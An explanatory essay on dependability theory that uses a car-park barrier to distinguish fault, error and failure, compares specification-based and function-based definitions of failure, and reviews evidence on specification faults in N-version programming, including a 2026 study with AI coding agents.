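# Failure and Specification in Dependability Theory

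## What do fault, error and failure mean?

Dependability theory is the branch of computer engineering that studies how computer systems go wrong and how their builders can make them trustworthy. It began with the electronic computers of the late 1940s and 1950s, whose parts were so unreliable that engineers ran circuits in duplicate or triplicate and compared the results. In 1980 a joint committee of the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing began work on the field's terminology. Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985, and a book in five languages followed in 1992. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr in 2004, sets out the vocabulary at length and defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted".

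Dependability theory explains a breakdown with three words that are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, Randell (2008) insists on keeping event, state and cause apart, whatever they are called. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the words differently. It adopts the definitions of the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault, the reverse of the order in the 2004 taxonomy.

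The definitions of fault, error and failure all depend on the definition of correct service. Whether an event was a failure therefore depends on the standard people use to judge the service. They might use the system's specification, the purpose behind that specification, or someone's judgment after the event. These standards often agree, so people may not notice that they have chosen one.

### The system and its service

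Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. These other entities make up the system's environment, and the boundary is where the system and its environment meet. The definitions apply to systems ranging from a single logic gate to a network of computers together with its operators. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system, and the analysis stops at components whose internal structure can't be discerned or isn't of interest.

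One example is a barrier at the exit of a car park. A loop of insulated wire lies in the road, and a vehicle above it lowers the loop's inductance. An electronics unit detects the change and signals a controller, as in the traffic-light systems that the US National Academies describe. In this barrier, the unit and controller are connected by a pair of wires, forming a circuit that is closed when a vehicle is present and open when the lane is clear. The loop runs from the ticket machine, where drivers stop, to a point beyond the arm, so a departing car is over it the whole way. The controller raises the arm when the driver inserts a paid ticket, and lowers it again once its input has shown "clear" for three seconds.

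The whole specification for that last movement is to lower the arm three seconds after the vehicle has left the detector. Delays of roughly this length are common. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) describes units that can hold their signal for up to 15 seconds after a vehicle has gone.

The function of the barrier is what it "is intended to do", though this phrase doesn't specify whose intention counts. Suppose the owner wants the arm to close the lane behind each car that has paid. The functional specification describes this function in terms of functionality (the arm goes down) and performance (after three seconds). Behaviour is what the system does to carry out the function, and the taxonomy treats it as a sequence of states. The external state is the part of the system's state that users can perceive, such as the position of the arm, and they perceive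 it at the service interface. The internal state includes the controller's timer, its memory and the voltage on its input. Service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and it is correct when it implements the function.

### From a broken wire to a falling arm

One of the two wires between the detector and the controller breaks, perhaps because it passes close to the arm's pivot and years of vibration have worn it through. The break is the fault. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would allow 256 combinations, and find 31 likely. This one is an internal, natural hardware fault that arose during use, and it is permanent in the sense that it lasts until somebody repairs the wire.

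The break holds the circuit open, which the controller records as an empty lane. While no car is on the loop, that record is correct and the fault is dormant. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives a smaller example of a dormant fault, an AND gate (a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1) with one input stuck at 0. The gate still gives the correct output for three of the four possible input pairs, but it outputs 0 instead of 1 when both inputs should be 1.

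Then a car drives onto the loop. The detector closes its contact, but the signal never reaches the controller, whose input still shows "clear". This false "clear" is the error. The car's arrival has activated the fault.

The driver pays, the arm goes up, and the error spreads inside the controller. Because the input shows "clear", the timer starts when it should not. When the timer reaches three seconds, the controller issues the command to lower the arm, which is also an error. Avižienis and colleagues call this internal propagation, in which computation successively turns one error into others. No driver could have perceived any of this yet. Then the motor turns and the arm starts down with the car still underneath. The error has reached the service interface, and that event is the failure. It is a timing failure because the arm made the right movement too soon, and it is also unsignaled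 because no alarm went off.

A moment later the arm strikes the roof of the car. The blow is a consequence of the failure, not the failure itself. If the driver had moved off faster, the arm might have come down early on an empty lane, perhaps without anyone noticing, but the service would still have deviated from correct service.

Many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy can stop them. For example, if a light beam had crossed the lane and the controller had kept the arm up while anything blocked the beam, the false "clear" would have stayed inside the system. Or the system may never use the erroneous part of its state. A driver who rolls onto the loop, cannot find a ticket and backs off again makes the controller's record false for a minute, but the record makes no difference because the arm stays down throughout.

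Engineers also cannot always make a fault produce its error. A broken loop wire can reconnect when the pavement shifts, as the Federal Highway Administration notes, and the detector then works on some days and not on others. The taxonomy calls a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation, and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. Most development faults that remain in large software are elusive because they activate only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests.

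The line between fault and error is less clear than the barrier example suggests. Avižienis and colleagues count interconnection and physical condition as part of a system's total state. A strict reader could therefore call the break an error from the first day, since it is a part of the state that may lead to a failure. Their worked examples, however, classify such defects as faults. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes a connection stuck at one value as a dormant fault until some input exposes it. The barrier example follows that usage.

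### Moving the boundary

An engineer must decide which system is under discussion before calling something a fault, an error or a failure. The same accident can be a failure of a cable and a fault in the car park system that includes the cable.

| System | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cable | Vibration at the pivot | A conductor worn thin | The wire parts and stops carrying the signal |
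| The barrier | The broken wire | The false "clear" in the controller | The arm comes down while the car is underneath |
| The car park | The barrier's failure | A damaged car blocking the exit lane | Drivers who have paid cannot leave |

The event that ends one row is the cause that opens the next. Avižienis and colleagues state this as a general rule: the failure of a component causes a fault in the system that contains it, and the failure of a whole system is an external fault for any other system that receives its service. The result is a chain that can run on in both directions:

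… → fault → error → failure → fault → error → failure → …

An activated fault leads to an error, an error that propagates leads to a failure, and a failure causes the next fault. Randell adds that the chain can also pass from one system to another that the first creates or sustains. For example, a defective design tool can leave a flaw in a chip.

Randell points out, though, that a component's failure need not be a fault for the larger system, because that depends on how the system relies on the component. A car park with a second exit and an attendant to direct drivers to it, for example, might still let everyone out with a short delay.

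The chain has no obvious first link when traced backward. One can ask why the wire wore through, why the installer ran it past the pivot, and why nobody inspected the work. In the earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues write that the concept of fault "serves to stop recursion". People stop at the cause that suits their purpose, so a maintenance engineer and a semiconductor physicist can name different faults for the same error.

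The most awkward case is the one where the system boundary is drawn around the controller alone. The broken wire is then an external fault, and on the 2004 account an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that makes the harm possible. The vulnerability here may be that the controller accepts an open circuit as proof of an empty lane. Whether the controller failed depends on how its function is described, although the wire, the signal and the dent stay the same. It failed if its function is to keep the arm up while a car is underneath, but it delivered correct service throughout if its function is to lower the arm after three seconds of open circuit.

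### Reliability and safety

Dependability has several attributes. A system is available if it is ready to deliver correct service when somebody needs it, and reliable if it keeps delivering that service without a break. It is safe if it has no catastrophic consequences for its users or their surroundings. Integrity means that the system has undergone no improper changes, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. Of these attributes, people most often confuse reliability and safety.

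A different broken wire shows how reliability differs from safety. *Single Channel Loop Detector*, Procon Electronics' manual for a unit suited to parking barriers, says that the output contact closes when a vehicle is present, when the loop is faulty or when the power is off. If the buried loop breaks, the controller therefore receives the same signal as it would from a car that never leaves, and the arm stays up. The barrier has failed because it no longer closes the lane, and its reliability has suffered as much as in the first accident, but the owner loses only some parking fees and nobody gets hurt. The detector doesn't protect against a break in the wires between the contact and the controller, because an open circuit is also the normal signal for an empty lane.

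According to the Federal Highway Administration, some early detectors with solid-state outputs sent no vehicle signal after a loop failure, while newer ones send a constant one. In its handbook, the agency considers a constant signal safer than none at road junctions.

Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity of a failure by comparing its harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. For a parking barrier, a failure that loses a few fees is minor. One that dents a car's roof does damage costing far more than a parking ticket, and one that brings the arm down on a motorcyclist's head is catastrophic.

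The earlier report turns reliability and safety into measures. Let *C* be the set of states in which the system delivers correct service, and *M* the set of states of incorrect service after a failure that was not catastrophic. Reliability measures how long the system stays in *C*. Safety measures how long it stays in *C* or *M*, which is the time to a catastrophic failure, so safety is "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". The second time is never shorter than the first. By this measure, a system cannot become unsafe without failing, whereas the plain definition of safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, does not mention failure.

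The attributes can also conflict. A barrier whose arm never came down would strike nobody, but it would be useless as a barrier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software agents, where stopping can preserve safety but prevent the agent from completing its task.

"Failure" on its own normally means a service failure, as in the barrier example. A development failure happens earlier, when a project runs out of money or time before the system is accepted for use. AAS, a project to replace ageing US air traffic control systems, failed in this way and wasted $1.5 billion. A dependability failure occurs when a system's service failures over a period are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The barrier would have a dependability failure if its owner could tolerate one early lowering a year but got one a week.

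Later writers often shorten the definition of a service failure. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) credits the dependability community with defining failure as a deviation of the service from its specification, and Wang and colleagues define it as a violation of the service specification. The change of wording makes no difference for the broken wire. The specification required the arm to stay up until three seconds after the car had left the detector, but the arm came down with the car still there, which the owner had not wanted either. It is less clear whether the barrier has failed if the wires, detector and controller all work, and the arm comes down exactly three seconds after the car has left the detector and hits someone.

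## Is failure a deviation from the written specification or from the intended function?

Suppose the arm hits a woman leaving the car park on foot, a few steps behind the car. The loop detects vehicles but not pedestrians, so the controller's input shows "clear" and the arm comes down on time. An engineer who judges the barrier by its specification will say that it did not fail, while one who considers what the owner wanted from it will probably say that it did.

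Older texts on dependability mostly define failure as a departure from the system's written specification, while the 2004 taxonomy defines it as a departure from the system's intended function, whatever the specification says.

### From "specified" to "intended"

In 1977 Melliar-Smith and Randell wrote that a failure occurs when a system "does not perform its service in the manner specified". Garnsworthy's *Fundamental Concepts for Fault Tolerant Systems* (1990) compared the definitions then in use and treated this one as the standard.

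In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, published a year after Melliar-Smith and Randell, Randell, Lee and Treleaven measured reliability against "some authoritative specification" of the system's behaviour. They rejected the view, held by some people, that reliability is how well a system matches its users' expectations, because expectations "can be mistaken and can change almost arbitrarily". Their example is a time-sharing service, in which many people use one computer at once, that tends to lose work in progress. Its users would probably learn to save copies often and would then be satisfied, although the computer still lost as much work as before. Randell and colleagues therefore kept reliability separate from reliance, which is how far people depend on the system.

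According to Garnsworthy, Anderson and Lee's 1981 book uses the authoritative specification as a test that can be applied in any situation to decide whether behaviour is acceptable, and its role is absolute for the purpose of definition. Garnsworthy points out that a specification with only this role does not have to be in a form that anyone could build from, or even exist when construction begins. If so, the car park's owner could write the barrier's authoritative specification after construction had begun, and include a line about pedestrians.

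A hint of this also appears in 1978, when Randell and colleagues listed a "misunderstood or inadequate specification" among the possible faults, including a specification of the service required from the whole system. If that specification is the only standard, it is hard to see how its inadequacy could lead to a failure. For a failure to occur, the service must depart from some better statement of what people required. So the early definitions were probably less tied to one document than their wording suggests.

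The word "expected" entered the definition of dependability in 1982, when Laprie described dependability as a system's ability to accomplish the tasks "which are expected from it". In 1988, Parhami's *From Defects to Failures* explained that replacing "specified" with "expected" makes the definition cover slips in the specification as well as poor design and implementation. Parhami had reservations about the change, arguing that realistic and precise expectations are simply another specification, possibly a higher-level one, and that if we expect too much, we can blame the system for our own mistake. Parhami's own definition of dependability returns to "specified actions" and "specified results", but a few pages later Parhami describes a failed system as one that "isn't delivering what is expected of it".

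"Expected" behaviour can also mean behaviour that meets the specification. In papers that Garnsworthy reviews, Avižienis defined a system's expected behaviour as a sequence of outputs that agrees with its initial specifications.

Definitions of failure referred to the specification for longer. According to Garnsworthy, Laprie defined failure in the 1980s as a deviation of the delivered service from the specified service. The 1992 book defines it as "deviation of the delivered service from compliance with the specification", a wording that *What Is Software Failure?* (Chillarege, 1996) quotes and rejects. Avižienis and colleagues say the field began analysing inadequate specifications in the next stage of the work, around 1995.

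By 2001 the function had replaced the specification in the definition of failure. In their report of that year, Avižienis and colleagues give two possible reasons for a failure: the system departs from its specification, or the specification itself "did not adequately describe its function". The 2004 paper has almost the same sentence. The definition therefore changed from "specified" to "intended" between 1992 and 2001, and the most likely reason is the work of the mid-1990s on inadequate specifications.

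### Service that complies and still fails

In the 2004 paper's discussion of service failures, Avižienis and colleagues write that they defined failure by the function of a system, "not with respect to the description of the function" in the specification. They argue that a service can comply with the specification and still be unacceptable to the users, which reveals a specification fault, a failure to describe the function adequately. Somebody may have left something out, misinterpreted a wish, made an unwarranted assumption or mistyped a number. People may recognise the event as a failure only afterwards, for instance from its consequences. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and identifying them may require judgement. Randell later developed this point by introducing a third party who does the judging.

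In the barrier example, the unwarranted assumption is that the lane is empty whenever the detector registers nothing. This assumption came to light when the woman was injured. On the 2004 account, the arm's descent was a failure when it happened, even though every component worked and nobody had yet noticed anything wrong with the specification.

This reasoning is weakest where it infers that the specification misdescribed the function because users find the service unacceptable. A driver who loses a ticket and has to pay for the whole day may find this unacceptable, but the owner may have intended it. The inference works only if the intended function includes being acceptable to users, and the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. The woman may not be a user, since the taxonomy defines a user as a system that receives service, and she was only walking past. In 2001 Avižienis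 and colleagues described a dependable system as one whose failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable "to the user(s)", but the 2004 paper has only "than is acceptable", without specifying to whom.

Conversely, a service can depart from its specification without anyone minding. If the barrier's timer runs slow and the arm takes four seconds, the service may still do everything the owner wanted. The 2004 paper gives non-compliance with the specification as one of the two reasons why a service fails, but its definition of failure mentions only the function, so a departure from the specification is not necessarily a failure.

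| Event | Specification-based definition | Function-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| The wire breaks and the arm comes down on a car | Failure | Failure |
| The arm comes down on time and hits the woman | No failure | Failure, if the owner intended the arm not to hit people |
| The arm comes down a second late on an empty lane | Failure | No failure, if the owner only wanted the lane closed before the next car |

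A specification can require too much. AAS, the abandoned replacement for US air traffic control systems, at first had a limit of 3 seconds of complete outage a year. In 1994, a new contract raised the limit to 5 minutes. A system that was down for one minute a year would have broken the first limit but met the second while delivering the same service. Avižienis and colleagues also count an unjustified choice of very high requirements as a fault in the specification.

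Many shorter accounts leave no room for a service that meets its specification and still fails. *An Introduction to Dependability* (Patterson, 2002) simplifies the committee's definitions for system administrators. In it, a system fails when "the actual behavior deviates from the specified behavior", and the specification is "an agreed description of the expected behavior". Patterson warns readers about other simplifications. For example, the scheme has no state for a service that is running badly but still running, and it treats a site like eBay as a single service. The article does not discuss what happens when the agreed description is wrong. It would be a little unfair to say that Patterson dropped the clause about inadequate specifications, though, because the article draws on Laprie's 1985 paper, which came before that clause was added.

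Red Hat's *Dependability*, a page of product documentation, also keeps the older wording, in which failure means that a service "no longer complies with its specification". *On the Engineering of Crucial Software*, a report on NASA-funded research, uses nearly the same phrase for software whose failure could endanger lives. Leaving out mistaken specifications matters more there, because they can kill someone just as programming mistakes can. Including them takes little space. Laprie's slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, show the whole chain from fault to failure on one page, with separate boxes for non-compliance and for an inadequate specification.

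### The case for the specification

The practical argument for a specification-based definition is that people can apply it before anything goes wrong, whereas they can't run an acceptance test for whatever the owner would have wanted. The owner and the installer can write "three seconds" into a contract, check it with a stopwatch at delivery, and settle a later dispute the same way.

It also lets engineers count failures. Patterson works through a storage system with one controller, one power supply, one fan, one cable and five disks. Each part has a mean time to failure, which is the average time it runs before failing. If failures are independent and the age of a part makes no difference, the failure rates add up. Per million hours, the controller contributes 2 failures, the power supply 5, the fan 5, the cable 1 and the five disks 5 between them:

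2 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 18 failures per million hours

The mean time to failure of the whole system is then 1,000,000 / 18, or about 55,555 hours. If a repair takes 24 hours on average, the system's availability is

55,555 / (55,555 + 24) ≈ 99.96%.

Calculating the mean time to failure requires everyone to distinguish service from interruption in the same way. If that distinction depended on customers' expectations, the mean time to failure could fall by half without any change in the disks.

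Garnsworthy gives the specification-based definition a mathematical form, which makes both its precision and its limits easier to see. Let *t* be the sequence of interactions that a system has had with its environment so far, and let *X* be a set of interactions that the environment now offers. A specification *P* is a rule that gives the value true or false for each pair (*t*, *X*). *P*(*t*, *X*) is true if it is acceptable for the system to have gone through *t* and then to refuse everything in *X*. If the behaviour up to now has been acceptable, the system fails with respect to *P* in exactly two cases:

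1. The system refuses to interact, although *X* contains an interaction *a* for which *P*(*t*, {*a*}) is false. In other words, it was not allowed to refuse *a*.
2. The system produces an output *a*, and *P* is false for the longer sequence, *t* followed by *a*, even with nothing refused.

An arm that stays up after the car has gone is an example of the first case, and one that comes down on a car is an example of the second. The accident with the woman is neither, because pedestrians do not appear in the barrier's specification and *P* allows the arm to come down three seconds after the car has left.

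The definition is just as clear when applied to specifications that no sensible person would accept. Garnsworthy arranges specifications in a hierarchy, and the one at the bottom can permit any behaviour, so no system can fail with respect to it. Something similar can happen by accident. Garnsworthy says that if a system accepts an input that *P* does not provide for, it has not failed and can never afterwards fail with respect to *P*, because *P* no longer predicts what it should do. A supplier liable only for failures in this sense therefore has some reason to keep the specification short.

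An early scheme by Cristian, which Garnsworthy also describes, partly addresses this problem. Cristian treats a design as a specification and a program, and looks for starting states from which the program does not finish in a way that satisfies the specification. If the specification gives no response for a possible input, Cristian calls this a specification fault. The scheme therefore catches omissions, but it misses a specification that gives a wrong response to every input, because a program that produces those responses satisfies the specification.

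### The case for the function

People buy a barrier to control a car park, and they want the specification because it helps them get one that works. Defining failure by intended function treats the specification as a means to that end, and gives engineers reason to check the specification itself. According to Avižienis and colleagues, confidence in a system requires justifying both that its specifications are adequate and that it is likely to meet them. If failure means only non-compliance, a project could thoroughly check that its system meets the specification, neglect whether the specification is adequate, and truthfully report that the system had never failed.

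Chillarege raises a more basic objection, that most software has no detailed specification. Hardware tends to come with reasonable specifications, so the 1992 definition suits it well, but software customers often neither get nor expect them. Chillarege would therefore say that software fails when it does not meet the customer's expectation, or when the customer cannot do useful work with it. About 90% of problems at customer call centres did not require a change to a program. They concerned installation, configuration, ordinary use or getting products to work together. These problems, which were not software failures on the traditional view, could all be failures on Chillarege's.

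The figure shows how much the choice of definition can change the count. It is weaker evidence that the new definition is right. Chillarege does not say which companies the data came from or how many calls they cover, and customers can be unable to do useful work because the manual is bad, or because they have not read a good one. Chillarege accepts that the new standard will be "a moving target", changing as technology and customers' knowledge change, which is precisely what Randell and colleagues complained about in 1978. Under such a standard, a program could start to fail because a competitor had released something better.

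An intended function is more stable than an expectation, because it belongs to the people who commission or build the system and doesn't change with every new customer. But it is much less definite than a written specification. The owner of the car park wanted the arm to close the lane behind each car that had paid, and the arm was doing that when it hit the woman. We can call this a failure only if we take the intention to be "close the lane without hitting anyone". The owner would surely agree to this if asked, but may never have said it or thought of it. Other additions are harder to settle, such as whether the owner also intended the arm to stop for a shopping trolley, or for a second driver following close behind without paying. The owner's answers after an accident may depend on who is asking and on who will have to pay.

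Parhami would reply that such an intention, once somebody has made it precise, is a higher-level specification. Garnsworthy goes further and claims that if one person says a system has failed and another says it has not, they "must be working with different specifications". The installer judges the barrier by the document and the owner by a specification that includes pedestrians, and each is right with respect to their own. Garnsworthy advises always stating which specification a system has failed to meet. This is good advice and removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't settle which specification should count. The owner also had no complete second specification in mind before the accident. Several would have fitted what the owner wanted, and they would have differed on the trolley.

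On balance, the function-based definition seems better for a theory of how systems go wrong. Under the specification-based definition, the woman's accident is not a failure, and the engineers have no reason to look for the fault behind it. People who use the function-based definition can still say whether the barrier complied with its specification, and can write a contract about that. However, they give up a count of failures that everyone can agree on in advance.

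### Philosophers on specification and malfunction

Philosophers of computing have had a version of the same dispute. Raymond Turner's *Specification* (2011) argues that something is a specification, and not merely a description, when people give it authority over the thing they are building, so that it determines what counts as correct. Programmers therefore correct a program that strays from its specification, whereas astronomers correct their theory, which is a description, when a planet strays from its predicted path.

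People can take back the authority they have given to a document, so this supports the specification-based definition less than it seems to. After the accident, the owner would want to change the specification and then have the barrier altered to match. The owner would be treating the specification much as an astronomer treats a theory, as a description that has turned out to be wrong, in this case about the barrier's function. Turner's argument explains why people normally correct the program when it disagrees with its specification, but it doesn't show that the specification cannot also be wrong.

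*On Malfunctioning Software* (Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two ways an artefact can malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions if it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do. It misfunctions if it may do what it is supposed to do but also has unintended and undesirable effects. The paper argues that software considered as a type (the program itself, not its particular copies) cannot dysfunction and can misfunction only in a limited sense. A car's brake can wear down until it no longer matches its design, but a program does not wear, so if it does the wrong thing, the mistake is in the design and every copy has it.

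The British standard BS 5760, as Garnsworthy quotes it, states that "software itself does not fail" and that faults already in it lead to system failures. According to Garnsworthy, this is because nothing inside software can turn a program that meets its specification into one that does not.

The point about wear is convincing, but whether it rules out dysfunction depends on the standard for how the software should behave. If the standard is the design, and the program is the design, no copy can fall short of it. But if the standard is the intended function, the whole type can fall short, because the designers may have misunderstood what their customer wanted. Dependability theory also applies "failure" to the service that a particular system delivers at a particular time. A design mistake in every copy is a fault, and a failure occurs each time it makes the service incorrect.

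The idea of a misfunction is useful for describing the barrier accident, however. The arm closed the lane behind a car that had paid, as the owner wanted, but it also hit a woman, which the owner did not want. With the word "misfunction", we can say both without pretending that the owner's wish to close the lane had included a wish about pedestrians all along. Avižienis and colleagues have no separate term for this, and on their definition the accident is a failure only if not hitting people was part of the barrier's function.

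## Where does a mistake in the specification sit in the chain from fault to failure?

The barrier's specification does not mention pedestrians. On the function-based definition, the arm failed when it came down on the woman, and this gap was the fault behind the failure. Avižienis and colleagues would class the gap as a development fault because somebody wrote the specification during development, which for them runs from when the user first presents an idea until the system passes its acceptance tests. It is also a human-made fault, a class they divide into omissions, where somebody did not act but should have, and commissions, where somebody acted wrongly.

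The missing line in the specification can be classed as an omission, because the specifier left out pedestrians, or as a commission, because the specifier made an unwarranted assumption about empty lanes. The choice doesn't affect anything later in the chain.

Whether the fault was deliberate matters more. A specifier who never thought of people on foot made a mistake that a checklist might have prevented. An owner who turned down a light beam because of its price made what Avižienis and colleagues call a bad decision, an intended action that was wrong. A checklist would not have helped, because the owner had already considered the question. Such decisions generally come from trade-offs with performance, ease of use or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

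In *Structure for Dependability*, a book edited by Besnard, Gacek and Jones (2006), the software engineer Michael Jackson describes a decision of this kind, made in a design rather than a specification. Two walkways in the Kansas City Hyatt were to hang one above the other on rods from the roof. The design was hard to fabricate, so the engineer accepted a change that doubled the force on the upper walkway's beams. The walkways fell in 1981 and killed 114 people. Jackson thinks the engineer rightly lost his licence. Avižienis and colleagues put faults due to incompetence in a separate class, and expect a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether a fault belongs in it.

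One of the eight viewpoints, which sorts faults into hardware and software, suits specification faults badly because a specification is neither. The barrier's fault presumably counts as software because it ended up in the controller's program.

### One system creates another

Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who works on formal specification, explains how the fault got into the program by treating the developers as a system too. In a chapter of the same book, Jones and Randell apply the chain from fault to failure to systems that create other systems. A failure in the creating system causes a fault in the system it creates. For example, a compiler with a bug can put bugs into a program whose source text had none, and a design team can design a flawed program.

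For the barrier, this produces two chains joined end to end:

1. **Fault in the development team:** the form that the specifier fills in for each new site has no question about people on foot.
2. **Error in the development team:** the specifier believes that only vehicles use the exit lane.
3. **Failure of the development team:** it issues a specification that does not adequately describe the barrier's function.
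4. **Fault in the barrier:** the controller's program lowers the arm after three seconds of "clear", whoever is underneath.
5. **Error in the barrier:** the controller issues the command to lower the arm while the woman is in the lane.
6. **Failure of the barrier:** the arm comes down on her.
7. **Harm:** she is injured.

The programmer, who works between steps 3 and 4, may have done everything right. Jones has a precise test for this, which Velykienė (2013), in *Applications of Dependable Computing Concepts to National Infrastructure Systems*, a thesis that he supervised, summarises. A system satisfies a specification if, for each operation that the specification describes, the system has a corresponding operation that respects it. Formal methods commonly describe an operation by a precondition, which must hold before it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. For lowering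 the arm, these might be:

- **pre(*x*):** in state *x*, the arm is up and the input has shown "clear" for three seconds.
- **post(*x*, *y*):** in the later state *y*, the arm is down.

The program satisfies this description if, from every state *x* where pre(*x*) is true, it reaches only states *y* where post(*x*, *y*) is true. It satisfies the description whether or not the woman is in the lane, because neither condition mentions her.

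In formal development, engineers often turn an abstract specification into a program in steps, showing at each step that the more detailed version keeps the properties of the one before. A mistake in the specification therefore remains even if every step is correct, and checking the programmer's work more carefully would not help. Velykienė cites Jackson's example of a valve mechanism that engineers might model as either on or off, although the real device can also stop in between.

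Jones's methods let developers write down what they assume about the environment while an operation runs, which he calls a rely condition. For the barrier, one such condition would be "Nobody is in the lane", and an owner who read it might have objected, but only if someone had thought to include it.

The double chain has two difficulties. Step 3 requires a standard for judging the team's own work. If the team's job was to write down what the owner asked for, and the owner never mentioned pedestrians, the team did its job. We could draw the boundary around the owner and the team together and say that they failed to describe what the owner wanted, but this again relies on an intention that nobody had expressed.

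The other difficulty is at step 6. Jones and Randell first call a failure a deviation from the intended function, and then a deviation from the specification, which they say may exist partly or wholly in the minds of users or owners. If "specification" means only the document, the barrier never failed, and the second chain contains no error or failure. The team's failure still led to the injury, but the theory has no account of what happened in between. The second half of the double chain therefore needs the definition based on intended function.

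### Which state is the error?

Even with the function-based definition, the error in step 5 is hard to find. The false "clear" that followed the broken wire was wrong under the specification, which required the input to show whether a vehicle was present. When the woman walks through, the input shows "clear" and there is no vehicle. The timer has counted three seconds correctly. Every value in the controller is the one the specification requires.

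There are at least three candidates for the error, and the command to lower the arm seems the best. It is a definite part of the system's state, it arises when the fault becomes active, and it leads directly to the failure. Another candidate is the program itself, because Avižienis and colleagues include stored information in a system's state. But then the error is the same thing as the fault, a difficulty that already arose with the broken wire. A third is the absence of any record of the woman, but the controller has no place for such a record, so we can't identify the error with any part of its state.

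The command is still an odd sort of error, because Jones and Randell define an error as an "unintended internal state" that could cause a failure, and the programmer intended the controller to issue this command after three seconds. The controller issues it after every car, usually over an empty lane, with the same values in its memory each time. An engineer with a complete printout of that memory could not tell on which occasion the woman was there. The command is an error only because the arm should not come down on people, a requirement that is part of the function but missing from the specification.

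For this reason, no run-time check derived from the specification alone can detect the error. Let *A* be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and *I* the set of behaviours that fit the intended function. The accident is a behaviour in *A* but not in *I*. A check derived from *A* raises an alarm only for behaviours outside *A*, so it doesn't detect the accident. To write a check that does, an engineer would have to know that this behaviour lies outside *I*, and the specification doesn't contain that information.

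The argument does not apply to a specification that contradicts itself. If one line requires the arm to be up and another requires it to be down in the same situation, no behaviour can satisfy both, and engineers can discover this without asking what the owner wanted. It also does not apply to checks that come from a source other than the specification. A light beam across the lane would have detected the woman, but an engineer who fits one already suspects that the loop is not enough.

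Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent if it is present but no message or signal has revealed it. In the barrier, the error stays latent until the arm moves, and even then the woman, not the system, reveals it.

### Several versions of the same mistake

Engineers sometimes guard against design faults with N-version programming, which Avižienis helped to propose. Separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter usually takes the majority answer. This works if the teams make different mistakes. But if the specification is clear but wrong, every team that follows it correctly builds the same wrong behaviour, so three controllers built correctly from the barrier's specification would all have lowered the arm on the woman.

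*Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (Voas and Kassab, 1997) proposes a way to find where such a mistake would matter most. Its example is a specification in which altitude is calculated by adding two quantities instead of subtracting one from the other. The method runs all the versions on a test input and records the vote. It then alters the calculated altitude in one version, makes a change of the same size in all the others, and checks whether the vote changes. If it does, that line of the specification should be rechecked. However, the method can't show that the line is wrong, because it uses the original vote as the standard. Voas and Kassab also leave out incomplete specifications, which they could not easily simulate, so their method would not have drawn attention to the missing pedestrians.

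Other researchers have studied people's actual mistakes. In 1983, Kelly and Avižienis reported an experiment with three specifications of the same problem, one in English and two in the more formal notations OBJ and PDL. Programmers wrote 18 programs from these specifications, and the programs ran on 100 inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the average failure rate as 0.27 for single programs and 0.20 for sets of three.

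Three programs seem to have bought little, but shared mistakes need not be the reason. If every program failed on 27% of inputs, independently of the others, at least two out of three would fail together at a rate of

3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³ ≈ 0.18.

That is close to the observed 0.20. The programs were so unreliable that voting could not have helped much. Knight and Leveson add that the inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. The separate specifications were also less independent than they look, because one person wrote all three and could have repeated the same misunderstanding in each.

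*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) provides better evidence. Bishop found that the specification was the major cause of faults common to several versions. In KFK, an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification, so testing had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. We would expect roughly this result if the tests were based on the same specification as the programs, although Bishop says only that design and coding faults tended to be found earlier.

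In another of the experiments Bishop reviews, the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection system. Every fault found by comparing the programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements specification, and none came from the design. Five faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions. So redundancy can expose a specification fault if the text is unclear enough for the teams to read it differently. The clearer a mistaken specification is, the more likely all the teams are to read it the same way, and then redundancy can't expose the mistake.

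*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a report on 20 programs written to do the same job, lists 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, which critics attacked, students wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of the programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

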